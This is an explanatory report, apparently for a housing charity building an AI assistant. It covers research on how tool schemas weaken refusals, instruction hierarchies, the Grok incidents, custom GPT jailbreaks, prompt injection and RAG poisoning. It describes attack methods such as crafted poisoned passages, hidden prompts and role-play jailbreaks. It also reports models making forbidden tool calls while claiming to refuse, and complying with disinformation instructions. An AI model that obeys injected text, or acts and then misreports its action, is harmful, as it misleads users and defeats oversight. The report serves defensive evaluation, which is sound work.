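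Length may weaken refusals specifically because accumulated text buries the original request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models that handle both images and text failed to refuse more often as they made more tool calls. Repeating the original request and image before the model's final decision reduced these failures by 7.6% on average. Burying the request therefore seems to be part of the problem in long tasks, but most of the failures remain unexplained.

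### Tool descriptions as a cue to act

The charity's assistant can book appointments, so its input includes a description of the booking tool. These descriptions usually follow a schema, a fixed structure of brackets, labelled fields and data types that software can read. Pan, Yang and colleagues found in *Tool Specifications Matter* (July 2026) that this format can weaken refusals.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received the same harmful requests in two versions. The chat version contained the model's default system prompt and the request. The agent version added a role description, instructions for using tools, and the tool descriptions. The model refused 58% of the requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

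To find out which addition was responsible, Pan and colleagues looked at the numbers inside the model. While processing an input, each layer of a model represents it as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Researchers can average the hidden states for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is known as the refusal direction, because pushing the hidden state along it can make a model refuse and pushing the other way can stop it refusing. A new request with hidden state h gets the refusal score

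s = (h · r) / |r|

where r is the refusal direction and |r| is its length. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), with length 5. A request with hidden state (3, 4) scores (9 + 16) / 5 = 5, and one with (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The first looks more like the harmful requests.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests and had a model change each one just enough to make it harmless. They used 70% of the pairs to find the refusal direction in chat and tested it on the rest.

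| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Adding a role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Adding instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Adding tool descriptions (full agent input) | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Ordinary chat, padded to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full agent input, tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
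| Full agent input, tool descriptions in nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest drop in all three models. Length explains little of the drop for Llama, where padding lowered the AUROC by 0.011 and the full agent input lowered it by 0.187. Length may explain more for Qwen, where padding lowered it by 0.034 and the full input by 0.115.

Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text reversed most of the drop. The new versions kept each tool's name, purpose and inputs but removed the brackets, field labels and data types. Replacing the meaningful words with nonsense while keeping the schema helped little or not at all. Pan and colleagues suggest that the schema becomes a cue to act because training models to use tools repeatedly pairs it with action. If so, the charity's booking tool could weaken refusals even of requests unrelated to bookings. However,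 the nonsense-word test measured internal scores, not refusals.

To test whether the internal change affects behaviour, Pan and colleagues measured how the schema shifts Llama's hidden state on harmful requests, then subtracted that shift while the model responded to the full agent input. A moderate subtraction raised refusals from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made 77.5% of the output unusable.

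### How far the refusal direction explains the problem

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight open models refused harmful requests as the task changed in steps from conversation to tool use. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation and 96% with a system prompt encouraging it to act as an agent. Its refusal rate fell to 55% when it could see the tools but had to reply in prose, and to 10% when it had to use them. All eight models refused less often once they could see the tools. The total drop was smallest for Gemma-4-12B, from 94% to 78%.

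The models' hidden states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. But at the same internal harm score, a model was less likely to refuse a request that came with tools, as if the threshold for refusing had risen. Rodríguez and colleagues did not compare schemas with plain text, so their results support the claim that tools weaken refusals but not the narrower claim about format.

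*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal involves several directions in a model's activations, rather than one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found partly separate directions for refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because the model lacks knowledge. Adding either direction also affected the reason the model gave.

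Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested how the refusal direction influences actions. Of the harmful requests that their five models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so access to tools may not account for the whole difference. Restoring the refusal score to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one.

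A model can also refuse a request in words after acting on it with a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then told the user that they couldn't help. The charity's assistant might look up the appointments of the man's former partner and then tell him that it can't discuss other people's appointments. A test based only on the reply would count this as a successful refusal.

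### SafeKeep

Pan and colleagues used their finding to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before an agent acts, its own model checks whether the request would be unsafe to carry out, using plain-text descriptions of the tools. If the request passes, the agent proceeds with the original tool schemas. Otherwise, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the reply with a refusal. SafeKeep doesn't require retraining or access to the model's internals.

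They tested it on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks and 176 similar harmless ones. To isolate the effect of the format, they also ran the check with the schemas left in place. The paper reports the refusal rate on harmful tasks and the accuracy over all tasks. Because the two groups are the same size, subtracting the refusal rate from twice the accuracy gives the share of harmless tasks handled correctly. The last three columns show this share.

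| Model | Harmful refused, no check | Harmful refused, check with schemas | Harmful refused, SafeKeep | Harmless correct, no check | Harmless correct, check with schemas | Harmless correct, SafeKeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 86% | 87% |
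| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 94% | 57% | 87% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% | 98% | 85% | 89% |

For Llama, the check was almost useless with schemas but very effective with plain text. Most of Gemini's improvement came from having a check at all. With GPT-5.4-mini, SafeKeep caught fewer harmful tasks than the check with schemas did, but handled far more harmless ones correctly.

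SafeKeep also cut the average success rate of attacks hidden in tool output from 25.6% to 2.5%. GPT-5.4-mini resisted all of these attacks without SafeKeep.

Pan and colleagues say that SafeKeep largely preserves agents' ability to do their tasks, and overall accuracy did rise, from 60.9% to 79.6%. But half the test tasks were harmful. If only one task in a hundred were harmful, accuracy would be about 97% without SafeKeep and 89% with it, based on the averages in the table. The real drop would probably be smaller, because most tenants' requests resemble harmful tasks less than AgentHarm's harmless tasks do. The charity would still need to count how many ordinary bookings the check blocked.

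### Pasted passages and tool calls

RAG-Safety-Bench also seems to conflict with the study of search agents by Yu and colleagues. They concluded that the loss of safety was largely independent of what the agents retrieved, since more or better documents had made little difference. In RAG-Safety-Bench, safety depended heavily on the content, and irrelevant articles made the models safer.

The two studies may have measured different causes. RAG-Safety-Bench pasted articles into the input, whereas Yu and colleagues' agents called search tools. If tool descriptions weaken refusals, giving the agents a search tool may have caused much of the damage before they retrieved any documents. That would explain why adding more documents or better ones changed so little. It is also compatible with Yu and colleagues' suggestions that retrieval makes a model treat its job as summarising information, or that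 instructions to search and answer override its safety training.

Other evidence suggests that tool calls are not the whole explanation. Most of the models An and colleagues tested became less safe with pasted passages and no tools. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models as plain chat, with pasted passages and as search agents. The agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as plain chat, but models given pasted passages were typically more harmful still, possibly because an agent can decide not to search. Zhan and colleagues also found that agents gave harmful answers more often when they had searched, especially when the search query was itself unsafe.

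A direct test would give one model the same harmful questions and the same passages in two runs, with the passages pasted into the input in one run and returned by a search tool in the other. A third run, with the search tool described but disabled, would show how much of the change in refusals comes from the description alone.

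## How far a builder's instructions can change the model's conduct

The tests described so far mostly changed the documents or the tools. The charity's caseworker also writes the assistant's instructions, which can affect every answer. Providers let builders change a great deal this way, but they try to train their models to keep certain rules whatever a builder writes.

### Who can overrule whom

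OpenAI sets out the intended order of authority in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels in the December 2025 version as root, system, developer (the builder) and user. OpenAI (2025) also describes defaults, which are OpenAI policies that builders and users may override.

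| Instruction | Example at the charity | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard rules (root and system) | Don't help anyone make a bomb | Neither the charity nor the tenant |
| The builder's instructions (developer) | Discuss only housing | OpenAI, but not the tenant |
| The user's instructions (user) | Explain that again in simpler words | OpenAI's hard rules and the charity |
| OpenAI's defaults | Don't be abusive | The charity or the tenant |

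In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to "roast" them. The request outranks the default against abuse, so the model should generally comply. But if the charity has told its assistant to stay polite, the assistant should decline, because the builder outranks the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, gives two rules for conflicts between instructions at the same level. An explicit instruction overrides an implied one, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, a later instruction overrides an earlier one. Instructions inside a retrieved document have no authority by default, though models sometimes obey them.

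OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about a model's limits, not the ranking of instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks Anthropic first, then "operators" (builders), then users. Under it, Claude should use judgement instead of always siding with the higher rank. Builders can restrict or loosen many defaults, but they can't turn Claude against its users. Even if the charity limits the assistant to housing, Claude should tell a tenant what it can't help with, and give basic safety information if someone's life is in danger.

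Both documents describe what the providers intend, which may differ from what their models do. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

### Role, tone, scope and values

A builder's instructions can set whom the assistant acts as, its tone, which subjects it covers and what it puts first when aims conflict. Each of these choices can have effects the builder didn't intend.

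| Kind | The charity's instruction | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Act as an experienced caseworker | Gives practical advice | Treats a stranger's request for a tenant's details as a colleague's |
| Tone | Be warm and match the tenant's way of speaking | Puts tenants at ease | Joins in when a tenant insults the neighbours |
| Scope | Discuss only housing | Declines requests for recipes | Turns away a tenant whose benefits problem caused the arrears |
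| Values | Put the tenant's interests before the landlord's | Explains the tenant's options first | Plays down the risk of withholding rent |

Real prompts mix the four. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) studied chatbots that website owners add through third-party plugins, and published a template that accounts for 33% of the prompts in use. The template gives the chatbot a helpful role and a friendly tone, and instructs it to stay in that role, answer only from the "training data" (apparently the material the site owner supplied), and end every reply on a positive note. The last instruction would suit a shop better than a charity whose users may be about to lose their homes.

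Only instructions about values state explicitly what the model should prioritize, but the other kinds can also change its priorities. Two incidents involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok answers posts on Musk's social network, X, when users mention it. Its replies changed abruptly twice in 2025, and both times xAI blamed Grok's instructions. The incidents are natural experiments, events in which one thing changes while most others stay the same.

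| | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Someone altered the bot's prompt on X without authorisation | A code update added a set of old instructions |
| What stayed the same | xAI's explanation involved no change to the model | The underlying model, according to xAI |
| What the bot did | Brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler |
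| How long it lasted | A few hours | 16 hours |

The May change, made early on the 14th, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa. Nothing in the question could have prompted this, so the altered instruction is by far the most likely cause. Afterwards xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompts without review.

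The July incident shows how a tone instruction can affect values. In a statement reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that no other service using a Grok model was affected. Its staff removed parts of the instructions to see what changed (a method called ablation) and singled out three lines. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led the bot to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread over refusing hateful requests. A charity that tells its assistant to match the tenant's way of speaking is using a milder version of the same instruction.

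xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, which copying the tone of other posts can't fully explain. There had also been another recent change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted. xAI removed that directive on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the same day that it switched the bot off. The timing alone therefore can't show which instruction did the damage, and outsiders have to rely on xAI's own tests to separate them.

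Grok's instructions also didn't supply the hateful content. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the models behind chatbots first train on unfiltered online data, and that the changes to Grok's instructions seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material. Instructions can bring out what a model learned in training, as related documents sometimes do.

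Reporters at the New York Times later ran a more controlled test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, which lets software use the model directly, and added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, in which xAI asked for politically incorrect answers, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

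By 11 July, the changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so the instructions did not control everything. A version for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

The incident resurfaced later that month through web search. Grok 4, a newer model, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had adjusted the prompts to mitigate the problem (quoted in Willison, 2025).

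### Builders who ask for false answers

xAI said that it hadn't intended either result. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a builder wants the model to mislead people. Their study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, used five leading models through their APIs. The system instructions told each model to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal, authoritative and scientific tone. The researchers then asked each model ten questions, twice each.

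Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave disinformation in 8 of its 20 answers. In a release from the University of South Australia (2025), one of the researchers took this partial resistance as proof that effective safeguards are technically achievable.

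In this test, the builder made the harmful request where the user would not see it. The user asked an ordinary question and would see only a confident answer. In most studies of refusals, the user knowingly makes the harmful request. The researchers also found that custom GPTs in OpenAI's store could be instructed to produce similar disinformation.

Because the study used only ten questions, it is better evidence that builders could do this than of how often each model would comply. It also tested models from 2024, mostly through APIs, where consumer products' filters may not apply.

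There seems to be no published repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. The closest follow-up, by some of the same researchers, is Modi, Alex and colleagues' *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), which tested six consumer chatbots in late November 2025. This time the user asked for the disinformation directly, by having the chatbot play a character, or as part of a story. The table shows how many of 30 requests of each kind succeeded.

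| Product and model | Direct request | Playing a character | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

The test used ChatGPT as OpenAI configures it, so ChatGPT's perfect score doesn't rule out that a builder could still turn its model into a disinformation chatbot. Gemini refused every direct request but complied with nearly all of the others, so testing only one kind of request can be misleading.

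ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both used OpenAI models, but Copilot produced disinformation for 60 of its 90 requests and ChatGPT for none. One product used GPT-5 and the other GPT-5.1, so the difference could lie in the model. In an earlier round in 2023, both used GPT-4, yet Copilot refused every direct request while ChatGPT complied with some. Unless the two companies ran different versions of GPT-4, something in the deployment layer around the model must have caused that difference.

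Another study of user requests, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested. Copilot, running an OpenAI model, produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

### Whether customising weakens safeguards

Few builders set out to cause harm, so the more important question is whether ordinary customisation accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. The largest test is by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They sampled 14,904 GPTs from OpenAI's store and wrote one fixed prompt for each of seven threats. They sent these automatically and recorded each GPT as vulnerable or not. They also tested eight of OpenAI's own models with the same prompts and concluded that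 custom GPTs are more vulnerable.

| Test | Custom GPTs that failed | OpenAI models that failed | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, requested through role-play | 96.5% | 4 of 8 | Failed |
| Revealing its own instructions | 92.9% | 0 of 8 | Passed |
| Writing a fake email from a bank | 91.2% | 0 of 8 | Passed |
| Writing a message that lures someone to a fake login page | 80.1% | 0 of 8 | Passed |
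| Writing malicious code, requested through a play | 69.5% | 2 of 8 | Failed |
| Listing piracy sites, supposedly to avoid them | 51.4% | 4 of 8 | Passed |
| Adopting a persona without rules | 6.0% | 1 of 8 | Failed |

The percentages cover about 4,650 GPTs, based on the counts for the nine categories. That is still a large sample, but it is far smaller than the headline number because the researchers tested only 200 GPTs in each of two large groups, "Other" and uncategorised. The paper's summary also implies that 31.36% of GPTs failed every test, but the detailed counts show that 31.36% failed six of the seven tests and only 2.47% failed all seven.

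The baseline is a bigger problem, because a fair comparison would test each GPT against the model it ran on. The GPTs dated from November 2023 to January 2024. When the researchers asked the most and least resistant ones which model they used, those that answered named ChatGPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo. Models often get such questions wrong, and GPT-4-turbo wasn't among the eight models in the baseline. Most of those eight were newer, so some of the gap may come from progress between models rather than from customising.

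If ChatGPT-4 is the right comparison, the results are mixed. It failed three of the tests, so customising can't have made it do worse on those. On one of them, 94% of the custom GPTs refused to adopt the persona without rules, which ChatGPT-4 had accepted. Perhaps a model that already has a role as a writing coach is less ready to take on another. ChatGPT-4 passed the remaining four tests and most custom GPTs failed them, but a single pass is weak evidence, because a model that writes the fake email half the time would also pass half the time.

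Using all eight models helps somewhat. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance that none fails is

(1 − p)^8

If the true failure rate were 31%, the chance of seeing no failures among eight models would be about 5%. That result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 10% or 20%, but hardly with 80% or 91%. The two tests on deceptive messages are the study's best evidence that customising weakened safeguards, provided that the eight models resemble the ones underneath the GPTs.

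Plain ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to reveal, so the study's 93% failure rate on revealing them shows a risk that comes with having such instructions, not a weakened refusal. The study's yes-or-no score also does not measure how harmful or usable an answer was. A list of piracy sites counts the same as instructions for explosives, and a vague story could count the same as working instructions if both received a "yes".

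Failure rates on the fake-login message ranged from 53.5% to 93.8% across categories of GPT, and those on the persona without rules ranged from about 2% for education GPTs to 19% for image-making ones. GPTs that reported the same underlying models were among both the most and the least resistant, which suggests that a builder's additions can strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. Ogundoyin and colleagues report that the more resistant GPTs typically had strict prompts with clear ethical limits.

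The study shows that simple attacks worked on most GPTs in the store, but it does not show how much customising contributed. The charity can measure the effect for its own assistant in an afternoon by running each prompt several times with and without the customisation.

### What the store let through

A provider can also check what builders make before listing it. Most evidence on this comes from examining GPTs already in OpenAI's store. Ogundoyin and colleagues cite a study by Rodriguez and others that evaluated 782 GPTs and found that more than half violated OpenAI's policies, and that popular GPTs were no more compliant than others. Ogundoyin and colleagues also found high failure rates among the most popular GPTs, so a tenant can't treat a high ranking as a sign of safety.

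In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions in the store were often too brief to explain what a GPT did and, in extreme cases, might not match its functions. The store also showed no ratings or reviews at the time, so users had little else to judge a GPT by. Users normally can't read a GPT's instructions, so they can't easily detect a false description.

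Some violations of OpenAI's rules show up only on closer inspection. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 actions, which connect GPTs to outside services. Several actions collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits. OpenAI also required builders to provide a privacy policy before publishing a GPT with actions. Only 5.8% of the actions clearly disclosed the data they collected, so checking that a policy existed evidently didn't ensure that it was accurate.

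These studies examined the store in its first year or so, and OpenAI may have improved its review since. They also can't show how many GPTs the review rejected. A check at publication would miss any changes a builder makes to the instructions later. It would also miss a fault like the one at xAI, where code added old instructions to a system that the company said it routinely tested before release.

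### How narrow instructions can make a system safer

Instructions can also reduce harm, as the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service did in the tests described earlier. A narrow scope can help even if it never mentions safety. An assistant that discusses only housing should decline a request for malicious code because it is off topic, and if it also declines questions about medicines, it can't give wrong advice about them.

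This protection doesn't extend to harmful requests within the permitted subject. Suppose the plain model would answer 100 of the harmful requests people might send the charity, 20 of them about housing. The scope instruction stops the assistant from answering 60 of the other 80. But acting as a caseworker makes it more willing to help with housing, so it now answers 40 harmful housing requests instead of 20. The total falls from 100 to 60, yet the man looking for his former partner's new address is more likely to get help.

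Scope instructions are also fairly easy to get around. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) calls both system prompts and separate relevance filters brittle. It studies ways to make a model accept only a narrow set of requests and reject all others, including kinds absent from its training data. For example, a model meant for another task should refuse to give a sandwich recipe. The paper shows that models can be restricted this way, but some of the methods require training, which a builder with only an instruction box can't do.

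A stricter limit can shut out people the charity wants to help. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes a lightweight filter for off-topic requests, warns that wrongful rejections may fall unevenly across groups of users and topics. A tenant facing eviction might write "they stopped my money and now I've got a letter" without mentioning housing. The charity should test its scope instruction on messages like this as well as on requests for recipes, and have the assistant ask a question before it turns anyone away.

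## How outsiders can steer a system through its documents

The caseworker writes the assistant's instructions, but other people write much of what it reads. Web search brings in pages by landlords and letting agents. Tenants upload letters they have received, and any colleague with access to a shared folder can edit a leaflet. Any of these people can change D, the retrieved passages, and so influence the answer. A chat with the same model but no search or files avoids this risk unless the user pastes in somebody else's text.

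The risk exists because the model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a name typed into a web form cannot run as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this kind of safeguard doesn't work reliably on ordinary language, which has no fixed form for commands.

### Orders, falsehoods and promotion

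Outsiders can use documents to influence an answer in three main ways.

| Method | What the text does | Example at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Gives the model an order | A web page has hidden text telling AI systems to recommend one letting agent |
| Corpus poisoning | States a chosen falsehood | A landlord edits a public wiki to say that tenants have three days to dispute a deduction |
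| Optimising for AI answers | Makes a page easier to find and quote | A removal firm adds clear headings and statistics to its guide to moving house |

The line between an injected instruction and ordinary content is not always clear. Suppose a tenant uploads a letter in which the landlord demands written acceptance of a deduction by Friday. The landlord meant the demand for the tenant and may never have thought about AI. An assistant that explains the demand treats the letter as information, but if it drafts the acceptance without being asked, it has wrongly followed the landlord's order, with the same effect as a deliberate injection.

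Poisoning can be impossible to tell from an innocent mistake. The charity's outdated handbook and a landlord's malicious edit could contain the same sentence about 28 days, and the assistant would treat them alike. Some poisoned passages also come close to injection. They don't give the model orders, but they falsely claim that other sources are out of date in order to influence which documents it trusts.

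Optimisation is often lawful, and it can make accurate information easier to find. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest and malicious optimisers both want visibility, but the honest ones keep to truthful, verifiable content. A letting agent could meet that standard with an accurate guide to deposit disputes that recommends its own paid service and leaves out a free one. A tenant might then pay for help unnecessarily, and a defence that screens for false documents would not flag the guide.

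The same guide would count as poisoning if the agent invented a success rate, and as injection if the guide contained hidden instructions to AI systems. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Microsoft report on companies that put hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links, which steered assistants toward recommending those companies. They also cite an incident in China, recorded by the OECD, in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products.

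US consumer protection rules require advertisers to label paid advertisements, but an assistant can drop the label when it uses a sponsored review in its answer. Wen and colleagues want platforms to disclose such commercial ties in the answer itself.

### The two conditions for poisoning

A false document does no harm while it sits unread in the store. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must select the planted passage, and the model must then adopt its answer. The success rate is therefore roughly

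P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given that it was retrieved)

Suppose the retriever selects the landlord's false page for 50% of questions about deposits, and the model repeats the false deadline in 40% of those cases. The attack succeeds on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the questions. Halving either factor halves the success rate, so the charity can work on whichever is easier to reduce.

Zou and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each of 100 questions and planted five passages per question among 2.7 million from Wikipedia. Their simulated attacker could not see the existing documents or query the model. The table compares four kinds of planted text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the model.

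| Planted text | Share of planted passages retrieved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but gives no answer | 100% | 3% |
| Tuned to force the answer but unlike the question | 0% | 2% |
| States the false answer, with no help for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Meets both conditions (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

The first two texts each met only one condition and almost always failed. The third succeeded more often than one might expect from its retrieval rate, probably because an attacker who plants five passages may need only one or two to be retrieved.

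The 97% success rate depended on a setting that favored the attacker. The retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model's input usually contained nothing that contradicted the false answer. When the retriever returned more than five, genuine passages entered the input and the success rate fell.

### One planted passage among ten

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a harder case for the attacker. Each question had one planted passage, and a standard system retrieved ten passages. Korn kept only the 921 questions for which the retriever normally found a passage with the right answer, so the model usually had to choose between conflicting documents. One version of the planted passage was an ordinary paragraph that stated the wrong answer, much like an innocent error. The crafted version also matched the question closely and discredited sources that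 contradicted it.

All four systems in the table used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

| System | Correct with no planted passage | Ordinary passage retrieved | Adopted when retrieved | Ordinary passage, overall success | Crafted passage, overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches once, then answers | 92.0% | about 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | about 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
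| Program that compares about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | about 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |
| Ten copies of the model that debate | 56.6% | about 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |

For the first system, the formula gives 0.615 × 0.521 = 32.0%, slightly less than the measured 32.8%. The difference presumably comes from questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer without the passage.

The formula also helps explain why the crafted passage did so much better. The retriever selected it almost every time. If the model had adopted it no more often than the ordinary passage, that alone would have raised the first system's success rate from about 33% to 52%. The rest of the rise, to 83%, came from its more persuasive text.

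Compared with the first system, the program that read thousands of passages was more likely to encounter the ordinary false passage but much less likely to adopt its claim. It may have compared the evidence more carefully, or one passage may have counted for little among so many. Korn's experiment can't separate the two explanations. The debating system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, and Korn cautions that its differences from the original design may have weakened it.

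The charity's assistant probably resembles the first system. Its store may also contain only one or two genuine passages on a subject, so there could be fewer genuine passages to counter a planted one than in Korn's test.

Ordinary parts of a product can make these attacks less effective. Many products have a reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and reorders the results. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% with Llama-3-8B, although the reranker had not been trained on any attacks. *Confundo* (2026) reports that splitting long documents into passages can also break up the planted text, so earlier attacks work less well in realistic systems. Both offer less protection against an attacker who expects them.

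Using a newer model helps only partly. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested AI agents for security work, built on Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini, and found that one poisoned document could sometimes change what an agent did. Newer models rejected some false claims but accepted others.

### Where the defences are

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 studies that appeared by the end of April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly presented attacks, 42 covered attacks that begin by tampering with material in the document store. Only 4 of the 56 that mainly presented defences covered ones that act at that stage, for example by recording where documents came from or tracing a bad answer to the passage responsible.

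Later defences can stop some of the attacks that begin in the store, so the imbalance doesn't mean that 38 attacks have no defence. But Xu and colleagues point out that many later defences search for text that seems abnormal, while recent attacks plant fluent passages that blend in. Few researchers tested their defences against attackers who knew how those defences worked.

The attacks and defences also differ in scope. Thirty-one of the attacks aimed at broad effects, such as slanting answers to future questions on a whole topic, but only two of the defences addressed such effects. A landlord who wants to mislead tenants about deposits would care about the whole topic, not just one wording of one question. These figures count papers, so they don't show how often anyone attacks real systems.

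A defence can also cause new errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. An overall success rate does not show these new errors.

### Three positions around a custom GPT

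Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, describe attackers who can type in a custom GPT's chat, control outside content that the GPT reads, or add a file to its knowledge. The researchers tested popular GPTs from OpenAI's store by trying to make the image, code and web tools do things that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as generating a violent picture.

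| Attacker's position | Image tool (48 GPTs) | Code tool (40 GPTs) | Web tool (65 GPTs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, basic request | 33.3% | 37.5% | 47.7% | 40.5% |
| Outside content | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| Knowledge file | 95.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 95.4% |

The same basic requests succeeded more than twice as often when they came from a document. Wu and colleagues suggest that the system's defences are weaker against instructions that don't come directly from the user.

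The "outside content" was text in an application, such as a code editor, that ChatGPT's desktop version could read. In both document tests, the researchers also told the GPT to open the document and follow its instructions, which an unsuspecting user would be unlikely to do. The tests therefore do not show that a hostile website could take over nine GPTs in ten.

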